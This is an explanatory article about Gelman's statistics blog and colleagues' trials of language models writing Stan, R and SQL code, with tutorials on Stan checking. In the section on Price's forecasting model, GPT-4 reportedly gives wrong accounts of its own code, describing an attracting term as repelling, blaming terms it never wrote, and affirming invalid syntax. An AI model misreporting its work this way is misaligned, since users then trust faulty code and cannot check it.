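# Andrew Gelman's blog on language models that write Stan and R code

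## The blog, the Stan language and how a Stan program is checked

Andrew Gelman, a professor of statistics and political science at Columbia University, writes a blog about applied statistics, *Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science*, with several colleagues. Since 2023 they have described on the blog what happens when they ask language models to write, debug and explain statistical code. A language model is an AI system, such as GPT-4 or Claude, that produces text and code in response to a prompt. Much of the code is in R, a programming language for statistics, or Stan, a language for specifying statistical models. Stan is also the name of the software that fits these models to data.

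Gelman clarified in *Stan attribution* (2015) that he did not write the Stan software and had never written a line of C++, the language Stan is built on. The post's list of developers credits him with modelling, training, fundraising and marketing, among other jobs. Bob Carpenter's entry starts with language design, parsing and code generation. Carpenter came to statistics from computational linguistics and joined the Flatiron Institute, a research centre in New York, in March 2020, according to the Simons Foundation's *Bob Carpenter, Ph.D*. Mitzi Morris, who also teaches Stan, is on the 2015 list for parsing, testing and C++.

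Phil Price is an applied statistician who uses Stan but does not develop it. In *Which AI coding assistant should I be using?*, he needed to match customers to their electricity meters across several database tables. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, studies data visualisation and reasoning under uncertainty. She has written papers with Gelman but is not on the 2015 list of developers. Co-bloggers usually sign their posts at the top, which helps distinguish Gelman's posts from those by Carpenter and Price, who ran most of the trials with Stan code.

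### A short Stan program

Suppose a teacher wants to know how many points an extra hour of study adds to a test score. The simplest model is a straight line with noise around it: score = a + b × hours + error, where the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation sigma. A Bayesian analysis also gives each unknown quantity a prior, a probability distribution that describes which values are plausible before anyone sees the data. The model takes a few lines of Stan code.

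```stan
data {
  int<lower=1> n;          // number of students
  vector[n] hours;         // hours of study
  vector[n] score;         // test scores
}
parameters {
  real a;                  // expected score with no study
  real b;                  // points gained per hour
  real<lower=0> sigma;     // spread around the line
}
model {
  a ~ normal(50, 20);
  b ~ normal(0, 5);
  sigma ~ exponential(0.1);
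  score ~ normal(a + b * hours, sigma);
}
```

The data block lists what the user must supply. According to Stan's *Program Blocks*, the software checks each value against its declaration while reading the data, so a list of the wrong length stops the run before fitting starts.

The parameters block lists the unknowns. The fitting algorithm proposes their values, so the program does not assign them. The declaration of sigma includes a lower limit of zero because a standard deviation cannot be negative. Internally, Stan works with the logarithm of sigma, which can take any value, and adds a correction term so that the results still refer to sigma.

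In the model block, each line with a tilde adds a term to a running total. For this program the total is

log p(a, b, sigma | data) = log normal(a | 50, 20) + log normal(b | 0, 5) + log exponential(sigma | 0.1) + Σ log normal(score | a + b × hours, sigma) + constant,

where the sum runs over the students. This is the logarithm of the posterior, the probability distribution of the unknowns once the data are taken into account. If the three prior lines were missing, the program would still run, with flat priors in their place; Stan's *Regression Models* introduces linear regression in just that form.

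Carpenter's *Stan Language Design History* (2017) describes the blocks as parts of a single function: the parameters are its arguments, the model block is its body, and the data are constants stored with it. A user may write anything in the body as long as it equals the log posterior up to a constant. This freedom lets people code unusual models, but it also means that the software cannot determine which posterior the user intended.

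To fit the model, Stan translates the program into C++, compiles it and draws samples from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). A chain starts from a guess at a, b and sigma and moves repeatedly to new values, so that over a long run it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. *Stan*, by Carpenter, Gelman and colleagues, describes the method used, the No-U-Turn sampler, which is a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. It treats the current values as the position of a particle on a surface that is low where the posterior density is high, gives the particle a random push and follows its path in small steps. Each step needs the slope of the surface, which Stan computes automatically from the program. By default, Stan runs four chains and keeps 1,000 draws from each. If 95% of the 4,000 draws of b fall between 1.7 and 2.3, that range is a 95% posterior interval for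 the gain per hour.

### Three ways for the code to be wrong

A Stan program can fail to compile, compile and run but sample badly, or run well but fit a different model from the one requested.

Failures to compile are the easiest to find. If the line for hours had "vector" without a size, the compiler would stop and print the line, the column and the missing piece, as in an example from the developers' chapter on using the Stan compiler. It also rejects programs that have the right structure but break the rules about types, for instance by storing a fraction in an integer variable. Carpenter chose this strictness deliberately. In BUGS, the older language from which he learned Bayesian modelling, a reader had to guess from context whether a variable was an integer or an array. He has compared programming without types to doing science without keeping track of units. With Stan's optional *Pedantic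 mode* switched on, the compiler also warns about a parameter that has no prior, or a standard deviation that the program allows to go negative.

Bad sampling can be detected only after a run, and most of it can be found with two numbers. One of them, R-hat, measures whether the separate chains agree. Its classic form is approximately √(1 + V/W), where W is the average variance within a chain and V is the variance of the chains' means. If the chains have settled on the same distribution, V is close to zero and R-hat is close to 1. If their means are as spread out as the draws within a single chain, R-hat is about 1.41. Gelman and Donald Rubin proposed the measure in 1992. In *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (2020), Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues showed that it could miss failures when a chain had heavy tails or when the chains differed in variance. Stan now reports a version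 that uses ranks.

The other number is the effective sample size, which is the number of independent draws that would be as informative as the draws in the chains. It is usually smaller than the actual number of draws because successive draws in a chain resemble one another. It equals the number of draws divided by 1 + 2 × (the sum of the correlations between draws one step apart, two steps apart and so on). For final results, Stan's *How to Diagnose and Resolve Convergence Problems* recommends an R-hat below 1.01 and an effective sample size above 100 per chain, or 400 for the usual four chains. Early in a project, an R-hat below 1.1 and an effective sample size above 20 are often enough.

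R-hat and the effective sample size don't show whether the sampler is efficiently exploring the wrong posterior. For example, somebody converting an old BUGS program to Stan might copy the numbers in a prior unchanged. BUGS describes a normal distribution by its precision, which is one divided by the variance, while Stan uses the standard deviation. A very vague prior in BUGS is dnorm(0, 0.0001), which has a standard deviation of 100. Copied into Stan, it becomes b ~ normal(0, 0.0001), which holds the slope very close to zero. The program compiles, and R-hat and the effective sample size should both look healthy.

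### Fake data with a known answer

Fake-data simulation catches this slip. The user picks true values for the parameters, generates data from them, fits the program to those data and checks whether the fit recovers the true values. For the teacher's model, the true values could be a = 50, b = 2 and sigma = 5, with 100 imaginary students whose study times are spread evenly between 0 and 10 hours. The slope should then have a posterior standard deviation of about 0.17, which is sigma divided by the square root of the summed squared deviations of the hours from their mean (5 / 29).

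| Quantity | True value | Typical result, correct program | Typical result, miscopied prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50 | 50 ± 1.0 | 60 ± 0.8 |
| b | 2 | 2.0 ± 0.17 | 0.0000 ± 0.0001 |
| sigma | 5 | 5.0 ± 0.35 | 7.7 ± 0.5 |

The slope estimated in any single run will differ a little from the true value of 2. An estimate of 1.9 with a 90% interval from 1.6 to 2.2 is a good recovery, since the interval contains 2 and is about as wide as the design implies. The faulty program gives a slope of zero with a narrow interval. The other two rows suggest why. The intercept now includes the average benefit of five hours' study, and sigma is larger because the rest of the effect of studying is counted as noise.

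A fit can pass this check even when its estimate is imprecise. In *Statistical Workflow*, Gelman, Vehtari and McElreath (2025) ran the check on a model of 20 rats given a toxin at four dose levels. In the model, the chance of death rises with the dose along an S-shaped curve. They set the true slope at 10.5. The fit gave 11.7 ± 5.7, with a 90% interval from 4.3 to 22.3, and they accepted this as a success.

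Then they repeated the simulation 100 times, and on some of the datasets the computation failed. For one dataset, the posterior mean for the slope was about 95,000, R-hat was 1.48 and the effective sample size was 7. The code was correct, but the simulated deaths at the four doses, out of five rats each, were 0, 0, 3 and 5. Only one dose had both survivors and deaths, so the fit kept improving as the curve through that point got steeper, and the flat prior did not stop the chains from drifting towards infinity. Gelman and his co-authors fixed the problem by putting normal(0, 5) priors on both coefficients and requiring the slope to be positive. On the real data, these changes lowered the estimated slope from 10.5 to 6.4. A bad R-hat can therefore come from the model or from sparse data as well as from a programming error, and a fix that helps the sampler may also change the estimates.

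Even with a perfect program, the true value will sometimes fall outside the interval. The intervals will contain the true value exactly as often as they should only if the user draws new true values from the prior in each repetition, a stricter procedure called simulation-based calibration checking. Checking with fake data compares the simulator with the Stan program, so it won't catch a misunderstanding of the problem that is built into both. It therefore works best when the two have different authors.

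Simulated data also follow the model's assumptions, whether or not those assumptions are true. If real students gain nothing after the sixth hour, a straight-line model will pass every test on data simulated from a straight line and still be wrong about the students. Only a comparison with real data can reveal that error. Gelman and his co-authors make this comparison by plotting the observed proportions of deaths together with 20 curves drawn from the posterior. A similar plot of the students' scores would also reveal the miscopied prior, because it would show a flat line running through rising scores, but the teacher couldn't tell from it whether the code or the theory was at fault.

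These checks assume that the data file is correct. In *7 1/2 Schools* (2026), Carpenter reports that Morris found a wrong row in a baseball dataset used in one of Carpenter's Stan case studies. The row mixed the records of two players named Williams and had been there for ten years. Morris found the error by going back to the paper the numbers came from.

### Writing and checking by hand

In May 2026 Gelman described how he writes Stan code without a language model. He was defending the use of such models against a critical reader in the comments on Carpenter's post *Alchemize*. To write a program, he looks through the published Stan case studies for something close to what he wants, takes matrix transformations from the User's Guide, and searches the web for the rest, perhaps finding a two-year-old thread on the Stan forums. After some experimenting, once the model looks reasonable and compiles,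 he simulates data to see whether the fit recovers the true values. He may then alter the model and run a calibration check. In a real application he also compares the fit with the data and watches for convergence problems.

Copying from published examples is also risky, as Carpenter's *Varying slopes and intercepts in Stan* (2024) shows. The post starts from a tutorial by Will Hipson on regressions in which every group has its own intercept and slope. One of Gelman's books used such a model for the relation between income and Republican voting, which differs from state to state. Carpenter thought the tutorial's code was better than the User's Guide's, but he found a bug. The program declares a general number of predictors, K, but the line that computes the expected outcome uses only the first two coefficients. The program is correct for K = 2, but with K = 5 it would still compile and the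 likelihood would ignore three of the predictors. (A two-by-two matrix in the program's last block would probably stop such a run with an error, though it wasn't put there as a check.) Carpenter advises writing the program explicitly for K = 2 and generalising later if needed.

Carpenter's own version handles any K. Observation n belongs to group j, and its outcome follows a normal distribution around x[n] · beta[j], where beta[j] holds that group's coefficients. The coefficient vectors come from a shared multivariate normal distribution. The model estimates its mean and covariance at the same time as the coefficients, so the estimates for groups with little data also draw on data from the other groups. The program samples standard normal variables, then scales, correlates and shifts them to produce the coefficients. This is equivalent to sampling the coefficients directly, and Carpenter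 chose it for efficiency and numerical stability. He first wrote the program for K = 2 with loops, then generalised it, then replaced the last loop with a built-in function.

For the check, he simulated 1,000 observations in 10 groups, with five coefficients per group and an error scale of 1.5. Stan took about 20 seconds. Every R-hat was below 1.01, the effective sample sizes were in the thousands, and all but a couple of the parameters fell within their 95% intervals. A couple of misses is roughly what to expect from 95% intervals on dozens of parameters.

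The job took Carpenter around three hours, including the simulations and the blog post, even though he had built this model many times before and, as he remarked, "I'm the one who designed the language!" He thought it would have gone much faster if he had not wanted code fit to publish as an example. He wrote the Stan program himself, but GPT-4 wrote the Python simulator from a single detailed prompt, and its code ran at the first attempt. He had asked for a covariance matrix of roughly unit scale, but GPT-4's method gives variances that average 5. That did no harm here, because the check compares the fit with whatever values the simulator actually used.

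Three hours is therefore a loose baseline, since it comes from one example and an exceptionally expert user. Price's experience is probably closer to an ordinary practitioner's. He had taken almost a full day to write and debug the time-series forecasting model in his *ChatGPT4 writes Stan code so I don't have to*.

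## Phil Price's forecasting model written with GPT-4

Price had already written the forecasting model by hand when he asked GPT-4 for it in April 2023, about a month after OpenAI released it. He is a freelance consultant who works mostly on electricity consumption and prices, as he explains in *The cleantech job market*. One of his clients owns refrigerated warehouses and spends around a billion dollars a year on electricity. To decide how much to buy in advance, the company needs to estimate its use next month, in six months and in a year. Price doesn't say what series he used in the GPT-4 trial, but one of GPT-4's replies mentions a variable named y_kwh, so it was probably electricity use in kilowatt-hours.

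The data were monthly, typically covering the past five to eight years. Price asked for a Stan program with four features:

- Each calendar month has its own effect, so that if March is high one year it is probably high the next.
- These effects can change over the years. If March falls sharply after a run of high years, the following March will probably be low too, rather than back at its old level.
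- The forecast follows the recent direction of the series. Several months of increases make a further increase likely.
- Forecasts stay away from a lower limit, y_low, and an upper limit, y_high. Price didn't want to cut the forecasts off at the limits afterwards. He wanted the limits to repel them, and only at short range.

He also asked for comments showing where the code handled each requirement, because this had seemed to help on an earlier project.

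### The first program

GPT-4 replied with a complete program and a list of the lines that implemented each feature. The program calculates an expected value for each month t:

y_hat[t] = mu + month_effect[month] + trend[t]

Here mu is the overall mean, month_effect holds one number for each of the 12 calendar months, and trend has a separate value for every month in the data. The observations vary around y_hat with standard deviation sigma_y.

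Price's post prints this program but does not go through it line by line. The reading below is not Price's, and by that reading the program fully meets only the first requirement.

The program has one effect per calendar month for the whole series, so the month effects cannot change over the years. Its line for "autocorrelation", month_effect[m] ~ normal(month_effect[m-1], sigma_month), ties March to February, but Price wanted to tie this year's March to last year's. Suppose March ran one unit above average for four years and one unit below for the next four. The program would tend to put the March effect near zero, and its forecast for the following March would be about one unit too high. To do what Price asked, the program would need a separate effect for each month of each year, with each March's effect centred on the previous March's.

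The trend has a similar problem. Each value follows a normal distribution centred on phi × trend[t-1], where phi is a number that Stan estimates. The expected change from one month to the next is (phi − 1) × trend[t-1], which depends on how high the trend is and not on whether it has been rising. If phi is 0.8 and the trend has climbed from 0 to 1 over several months, the expected value falls to 0.8 the next month. To carry a rise forward, the model would need a separate slope term. The forecasting code also computes phi × trend[T] once, from the last month of data, and uses it for every future month. A forecast for a year ahead therefore has the same trend as one for next month, with no extra uncertainty from the months in between.

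The limits went wrong in two ways. First, the program applies them only to the months already observed. It generates the forecasts in a later block, which Stan runs after each draw and which doesn't affect the posterior. Even a correct repulsion would have affected the forecasts only through the estimated parameters.

Second, the upper limit pulls when it should push. For both limits the program uses the function normal_lccdf(c | m, s), the logarithm of the probability that a normal variable with mean m and standard deviation s exceeds c. At the lower limit this is right. The probability of exceeding y_low is close to 1 when y_hat is well above it, so the logarithm is close to zero, and as y_hat falls below the limit the logarithm becomes strongly negative. At the upper limit the same function rewards high values. The correct choice there is normal_lcdf, the logarithm of the probability of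 falling below c. With y_high = 2 and sigma_y = 1, the two compare as follows:

| y_hat | Upper-limit term in the program | Term that would repel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.78 | −0.02 |
| 1 | −1.84 | −0.17 |
| 2 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 3 | −0.17 | −1.84 |
| 4 | −0.02 | −3.78 |

Stan adds these numbers to the log posterior, so larger values make a fit more probable. The program's term is large enough to distort the fit. For a single month with an observed value of 0 and sigma_y fixed at 1, the best-fitting y_hat would be about 1.3. The pull also gets stronger the further y_hat falls below the limit, but Price had asked for a force noticeable only near it. The term also pushes sigma_y upward, since with y_hat at 0 it rises from −3.78 to −1.84 when sigma_y doubles. A larger sigma_y spreads the forecasts out in both directions.

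GPT-4's explanation made this harder to see. When Price asked how the limits worked, the reply was that each term increases as y_hat gets closer to the limit, and that this repels the forecasts. But a term that increases near a limit attracts them. The code for the lower limit was right, but the explanation described it incorrectly. The term for the upper limit does increase as described, so it attracts forecasts instead of repelling them. Somebody who read the explanation without working out a value or two could easily have accepted it.

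### The failed forecasts and the repairs

Before running the model, Price asked whether he should standardise the data by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. GPT-4 recommended it and offered to do it within the Stan program. Price preferred to do it outside Stan, so GPT-4 wrote a Python script that standardised the data and the limits, ran Stan and converted the forecasts back to the original units.

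Price set the lower limit at half the smallest value in the data and the upper limit at twice the largest. Many forecasts fell well outside these limits in both directions. He asked whether he had misunderstood the limits or the code had a mistake.

GPT-4 attributed the problem to limits that were still in the original units, although its own script had already converted them. Price replied that he was doing much the same thing and still had the problem. GPT-4 then attributed it to the program's Cauchy terms not repelling strongly enough, but the first program has no Cauchy terms. Either Price left a revision out of the transcript or GPT-4 was describing code that he had never run.

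In any case, those terms would have attracted y_hat to the limits rather than repelled it. They add the log density of a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, centred on each limit with a scale of 0.01. The density is highest at its centre. With one limit alone, a y_hat exactly on it gets about 10,000 times the weight of a y_hat one unit away (the ratio is 1 + (1/0.01)²). Between the two limits, the combined terms push y_hat towards the nearer one.

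GPT-4 then proposed a replacement that it called a truncated normal distribution, but the code was a pair of normal_lcdf terms, again with a scale of 0.01. This corrected the upper limit but broke the lower one, because the log probability of falling below y_low is highest when y_hat is below y_low. Because the scale is so small, a y_hat one unit above the lower limit, where Price wanted it, would lose about 5,000 points of log posterior. The lower-limit function from the first program and the upper-limit function from this one would have worked together.

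Price couldn't see the effect because the new program stopped with an error when it tried to read element 62 of a list with 61 elements. The limits now covered the future months too, which was an improvement, but y_hat existed only for the 61 months of data. GPT-4 then lengthened the list but added no code to fill the new elements. Stan treats unfilled elements as "not a number", so this version would most likely have failed before drawing a single sample.

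Price ended the transcript there and finished the job in about another hour. He listed what had gone wrong over the whole session: loops that ran over the wrong range, variables calculated in the wrong block, his own cut-and-paste error, and "a rather fundamental problem" with the truncated normal approach. He replaced that approach with what he called a sort of exponential repulsion.

He did not print the formula. One form that fits the description subtracts exp(−(y_hat − y_low)/s) and exp(−(y_high − y_hat)/s) from the log posterior. This penalty would have little effect on a forecast in the middle of the range. If s is 0.1, it is 0.00005 one unit inside a limit, 0.37 a tenth of a unit inside, 1 at the limit and 7.4 two tenths of a unit beyond it.

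Price was satisfied that the final program did what he wanted, and he described it as very similar to his handwritten one. His list doesn't mention the month effects or the trend, so he may have fixed them during the last hour or left them as they were. The faulty limits were noticeable because they put forecasts in impossible places. A March effect that can't drift is harder to notice because its forecasts look plausible. Finding it would take a close reading of the code or a test on fake data with a drifting March effect.

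### An intern who forgets

Price compared the session to working with a good intern programmer, "rather forgetful and a bit scattered". Often, he and GPT-4 would agree to change a piece of code, and two minutes later the old version would be back. GPT-4 also produced a line beginning "target -=", which looked odd to him. When he asked whether the syntax was acceptable, GPT-4 wrongly answered that it was. Stan lets a program add to the log posterior with "target +=" but has no matching operator for subtraction.

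The compiler would have caught that mistake anyway. Price was more concerned about code that runs but does something he didn't ask for, which GPT-4 had given him on both this project and his other serious one. Sometimes the code implemented a different model from the one he had specified, and sometimes it prepared the data incorrectly. He had hoped that asking GPT-4 to label each feature in the code would prevent this, but it didn't.

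Some of the trouble may have come from Stan itself. A commenter pointed out that there is little Stan code online and that writing it is unlike ordinary programming. Bob Carpenter later wrote in *ChatGPT o1-preview can code Stan* (2024) that the shortage of Stan material on the web was a likely reason early versions of ChatGPT were not good at Stan.

When another commenter objected that such systems generate a lot of buggy code, Price answered, "But so do I!" He thought GPT-4 made fewer mistakes than he did, and it was fast enough for him to try several models in the time he would need to code one. It could also fix almost any error once he told it where the error was, so he suggested adding a separate module to check the syntax and feed the errors back automatically. That module would have caught "target -=", and one that also ran the program would have caught the missing 62nd element. Neither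 would have detected that a limit was pulling in the wrong direction, because a program with that mistake still compiles and runs.

### Was it faster?

The whole job took about 2.5 hours, and Price remembered spending about six on the handwritten version. He called this a huge speedup and expected to get faster with practice.

Several readers doubted the comparison. One, whom Price calls Jessica, asked whether writing the model by hand a second time wouldn't also have taken less than six hours. Another pointed out that Price had the experience of the first six hours when he used GPT-4, and asked how long he would have needed without that experience. A third was reminded of the standard argument for randomised trials over comparisons with historical records.

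Price agreed that writing and debugging his own model had helped. He guessed that without that experience he would have needed another half hour or hour with GPT-4, or "just possibly, two hours". A first attempt with GPT-4 would then have taken 3 to 4.5 hours, still saving a quarter to a half of the time.

This answers the second reader's question better than Jessica's. It compares two first attempts, which is what matters to someone starting a new model, but the correction is Price's guess, and both times come from one person working on one problem. Nobody timed a second attempt by hand. If Price could have rewritten the model from memory in two hours, GPT-4 saved him no time that day. Two hours may also be too small a correction for a user who has never built such a model. Price knew what a working version looked like and kept going until he had one. Someone without that knowledge might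 have stopped sooner, at the first program that ran, and ended up with the wrong model.

Price doubted that he would ever again write code completely by hand. He told a sceptical commenter that within a year, perhaps less, a person would be "a fool not to use" such tools.

### The database query and Claude Code

Two years later Price was less pleased. He often had ChatGPT write code to his instructions, and he almost always got much better code in much less time than if he had written it all himself, but it also failed in ways that frustrated him. In 2025 he described one such failure by o4-mini-high. This is o4-mini, which OpenAI released that April, set to use more computation on its answers.

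The task was to write a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving information from databases. Price needed to find the customers in a certain group in one table and look up their locations and electricity meters in a second. A third table held the dates and times when the group had been selected for some kind of action, and a fourth held each meter's electricity consumption at those times. Column names differed between tables, so customer_id in one was customer_number in another. Price thought the query was somewhat involved but not extremely complicated, and he expected ChatGPT to handle it easily.

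Each version it proposed failed, for example because it had matched the names at some of the steps but not all of them. When Price pointed out a problem, the new version had a different one. He tried an option that made the model work on the problem for much longer, but the code still had bugs. He ended up spending more time on it than writing the query himself would have taken. He gave no figures, so this estimate is looser than the one for the forecasting model. The errors were easier to notice, though, because the queries mostly failed outright, whereas the forecasting program had run and given wrong answers.

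A friend recommended Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which is a language model that can read files, run code and revise its work in a loop. Price liked the idea of a tool that could scan a whole project and use it as context, but it also scared him, because he didn't know what would stop it from reading files he didn't want it to read. ChatGPT, despite its faults, had access only to what he gave it. He expected some readers to think him paranoid and others to think him not nearly cynical enough about AI companies.

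Price had made the same distinction in 2023, in the comments on his first post. A reader named Daniel refused to use ChatGPT because OpenAI could see whatever people typed into it. Price replied that he had nothing to hide in a model he was publishing on a blog, and that ChatGPT received only the code he pasted. He was more worried about GitHub Copilot, which works inside the editor and completes code as the user types. It sometimes suggested fragments that looked like other people's work, and he thought it might one day suggest somebody's password. He would not use it on any file that contained anything he wanted to keep secret.

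This caution probably made the database query harder. A tool with access to the four tables could have looked up the column names and run each version of the query itself, but ChatGPT relied on Price to describe the tables and report every error. He ended by asking readers for an assistant that writes good code without the risk that a company will use his information in ways he doesn't like. He does not appear to have written about coding assistants on the blog since.

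## Bob Carpenter's tests with o1-preview, GPT-5 and Claude

Carpenter had found the first versions of ChatGPT weak at Stan, and later recalled that GPT-3.5 could barely write a valid Stan program for linear regression. His opinion changed in October 2024, when he tried o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. He had heard about the model from *Can ChatGPT help construct non-trivial statistical models?*, a post in which Keith Goldfeld of New York University tried ChatGPT on a Bayesian model with flexible curves. o1-preview took 15 to 150 seconds to reply, and Carpenter thought the replies were worth the wait.

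### Galileo's ramp in 2024

Carpenter wanted an example from science for a tutorial on Bayesian workflow, the cycle of building, fitting, checking and revising a model. He chose Galileo's experiment timing a ball as it rolled down a ramp. Those times, combined with Newton's later mechanics, give an estimate of g, the acceleration due to gravity. Carpenter asked o1-preview to derive the physics and then write the Stan program.

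A rolling ball gains speed more slowly than a block sliding without friction, because some of the energy goes into making the ball spin. For a solid sphere, the energy of the spin is two-fifths of the energy of the forward motion, so the ball's acceleration is 1/(1 + 2/5), or 5/7, of the block's. On a ramp of length s and height h, the block accelerates at g × h/s and the ball at a = 5gh/(7s). Starting from rest, the ball covers the distance s = ½at² in time t, which gives

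t = √(14s² / (5gh)).

Carpenter's simulated ramp has a horizontal base of 5 metres and a height of 2.5 metres, so s² = 5² + 2.5² = 31.25. With g = 9.81, the ball takes about 1.89 seconds to reach the bottom, and the block would take 1.60. Applying the block's formula to the ball's times would give an estimate for g of about 7.0, and neither R-hat nor the effective sample size would show the mistake. Carpenter couldn't remember enough school physics to derive the formula himself, so he checked online tutorials. As far as he could tell, o1-preview got all the algebra right, whereas earlier versions of ChatGPT had often made mistakes.

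By then he had written the Stan program, which he called "one thing I can still do better than GPT". The version from o1-preview was close to his but had looser priors. His own prior for g puts 95% of the probability between about 6 and 16 metres per second squared. The difference in priors would hardly matter for his simulated data. The 100 timings have errors of about 10% each, so together they determine the typical time to within about 1%, and therefore g to within about 2%, or 0.2 metres per second squared.

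Carpenter was less happy with his own choice of error distribution. He used a lognormal just to keep the times positive, but it makes the error proportional to the time. He suspected that real timing errors depend on the precision of the clock and don't grow with the time. A more general model would also allow for a clock that consistently runs fast or slow.

In the printed code, "length" means the horizontal base of the ramp in both the simulator and the Stan program. A user who entered the length of the sloping surface instead would get an estimate of g 20% too high for a ramp with these measurements. One line of the Python script, which Carpenter assembled from the model's output, is missing braces and would stop the script. The corrected line is directly below it, so the faulty one is probably left over from editing.

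The printed Stan program also declares g and sigma without lower limits, although both must be positive. The blog software probably removed the limits, which Stan programs put in angle brackets. A commenter on one of Carpenter's later posts suspected that the software had removed some of the bracketed text. Missing limits in code on the blog are therefore not evidence that Carpenter or a language model left them out.

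### Claude's case study in 2026

In June 2026 Carpenter returned to the experiment and wrote no code. *LLM-generated Stan case study on Galielo's inclined plane experiment* describes how he gave Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, a single prompt that he typed in a couple of minutes and called "sloppy". He asked for a case study in Quarto, a format that combines text, code and results in one document, with a mathematical description of the model, a Stan program, a Python simulation and plots. He specified the software libraries and asked for a plain summary table as the only output from the fit. The prompt mentioned Galileo's water clock and g but contained no other physics, and he left the choice of priors and error distribution to Claude.

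Claude finished in well under five minutes, before Carpenter got back to his desk with coffee. He compared this with the several hours Gelman had spent on a basketball case study posted the same day, but added that his own example was much simpler and that he hadn't needed to think through any details first. He had no objection to the history, mathematics, code or plots, and would have given a student an A for the work. To embed the plots and other resources in the web page, he asked Claude a follow-up question and then added a line of configuration himself, which was the only manual fix.

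Claude wrote all of the text and code in *Estimating g from Galileo's Water Clock* (2026), but Carpenter listed himself as the author. His reasons were that he is responsible for the content and that an AI cannot own copyright in the United States. The rendered page shows only "Case study" where the author's name should be.

The case study follows Galileo's method more closely than the 2024 version. Galileo had no stopwatch, so he let water run out of a vessel during each roll and weighed it. If the water flows at r grams per second and the ramp rises at an angle θ, the weight collected while the ball rolls a distance d is

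w = r × √(2 × (7/5) × d / (g sin θ)).

The square root is equivalent to o1-preview's formula. Setting d = s and sin θ = h/s turns one into the other, so the two formulas describe the same physics.

Claude also pointed out a limit of the experiment that Carpenter hadn't asked about. The formula depends on the flow rate r and on g only through r/√g, so doubling r and quadrupling g would give the same weights of water. The experimenter can't estimate both from timed rolls alone and has to measure the flow rate independently, so Claude's program takes r as known.

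Claude simulated 25 rolls, five at each distance from 1 to 5 metres, with a true g of 9.81, a flow of 50 grams per second and a weighing error of 3 grams. The fit estimated g as 9.83 ± 0.09, with a 90% interval from 9.69 to 9.99, an R-hat of 1.002 and an effective sample size of about 2,500 from 4,000 draws. The case study lists uncertainty about the flow rate as a possible extension. Without that extension, the interval would be too narrow for real data, because g depends on the square of the flow rate. A 1% error in the flow rate would shift the estimate by about 0.2, twice the reported uncertainty.

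Recovering 9.81 is also weak evidence that the physics is correct, because Claude used the same factor of 7/5 in both the simulator and the Stan program. If Claude had used the sliding block's formula in both, the fit would have recovered 9.81 just as well. The factor would be larger than 7/5 for a real ball that rides on the two edges of a groove instead of on the bottom, because the ball spins faster for the same forward speed.

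### Gelman's measurement-error model

Between the two Galileo trials, Carpenter gave GPT-5 a harder statistical problem and had a better way to check the answer. Gelman often complained that Stan's default settings took too long to give a rough answer. Carpenter was working with colleagues on faster samplers, so he asked Gelman for a test case. In *Show, don't tell* (2025), he printed the model Gelman sent, a regression of y on x in which the analyst sees only x_star, a noisy measurement of x.

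In *simulation to understand measurement error in regression* (2024), Gelman had shown a class how such noise affects an ordinary regression. He simulated 1,000 points with x between 0 and 10 and a true slope of 0.3, then added noise with a standard deviation of 4 to x. The noise spreads the points sideways without changing y, which flattens the fitted line. The expected slope is the true slope times the variance of x divided by the variance of the noisy x, which is 0.3 × 8.3/24.3, or about 0.10. Noise added to y makes the slope less certain but does not flatten it on average.

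The model corrects for this by describing how the true values, the measurements and the outcomes arise. For each case n,

x[n] ~ normal(mu_x, sigma_x)

x_star[n] ~ normal(x[n], sigma_x_star)

y[n] ~ normal(a + b × x[n], sigma).

The chapter *Measurement Error and Meta-Analysis* in the Stan User's Guide sets up the regression in the same way. Each true x is a latent (unobserved) variable that Stan has to sample. With 1,000 cases there would be 1,005 unknowns: the 1,000 values of x, plus a, b, mu_x, sigma and sigma_x.

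The user must supply sigma_x_star, the size of the measurement noise. Under this model, x_star and y follow a joint normal distribution, which is described by five numbers (two means, two variances and a covariance). These can determine at most five unknowns, and the measurement noise would be a sixth. A user on the Stan forum had this problem in *Fitting issues for model with measurement error*, with a very similar program that also estimated the measurement noise. Some of the effective sample sizes were around 10 until the user simulated several measurements of each x.

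Gelman's program did not have that problem but still sampled badly. Carpenter thought the flat priors and the way the program coded the latent x were likely causes. Every x has to be close to mu_x when sigma_x is small but can spread out when sigma_x is large. This can give the posterior a funnel shape, and a step size that suits the wide end is too big for the narrow end. In the title of an earlier post about the same model, Gelman had blamed a funnel for the trouble.

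Carpenter added weakly informative priors and had Stan sample standardised values of x and then rescale them, much as in his program for varying slopes. The code on the blog lacks this change, which is also written in angle brackets. The new program fitted better, but with four chains of 1,000 draws some R-hat values were still above 1.2. With ten times as many iterations the chains agreed, but the effective sample size was only about 1/100 of the number of draws.

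### How GPT-5 removed the latent x

Carpenter suspected he could marginalize x, or remove it from the model by integrating over its possible values. Everything in the model was normally distributed, so the integral probably had an exact answer. But he described himself as terrible at this kind of mathematics, and the colleagues he might have asked weren't around. He pasted the program into GPT-5 and asked whether x could be removed, offering to change the priors on the standard deviations if that would help. GPT-5 kept the priors unchanged and returned a complete program with five unknowns.

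The derivation has three steps. First, x_star is the sum of a normal variable, x, and independent normal noise, so their variances add:

x_star ~ normal(mu_x, √(sigma_x² + sigma_x_star²)).

The second step finds what a measurement implies about the true x. The density of x given x_star is proportional to the product of two normal densities, and the exponent of that product is

−½ × [(x − mu_x)²/sigma_x² + (x_star − x)²/sigma_x_star²].

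Collecting the terms in x² and x and completing the square gives another normal density, with variance v and mean m:

v = 1 / (1/sigma_x² + 1/sigma_x_star²)

m = v × (mu_x/sigma_x² + x_star/sigma_x_star²).

The mean is a compromise between the measurement and the average of the population, with more weight on whichever has the smaller variance.

The third step carries this over to y, which equals a + b × x plus an error with standard deviation sigma. Given the measurement, x has mean m and variance v, so b × x has mean b × m and variance b² × v. Adding the variance of the error gives

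y ~ normal(a + b × m, √(sigma² + b² × v)).

The distributions of x_star and of y given x_star replace the three lines of the original model, and x no longer appears. Suppose mu_x = 0, sigma_x = 1, a = 0, b = 2 and sigma = 1, and a measurement gives x_star = 2. The result depends on the measurement noise:

| sigma_x_star | Variance of x (v) | Mean of x (m) | Mean of y | Standard deviation of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
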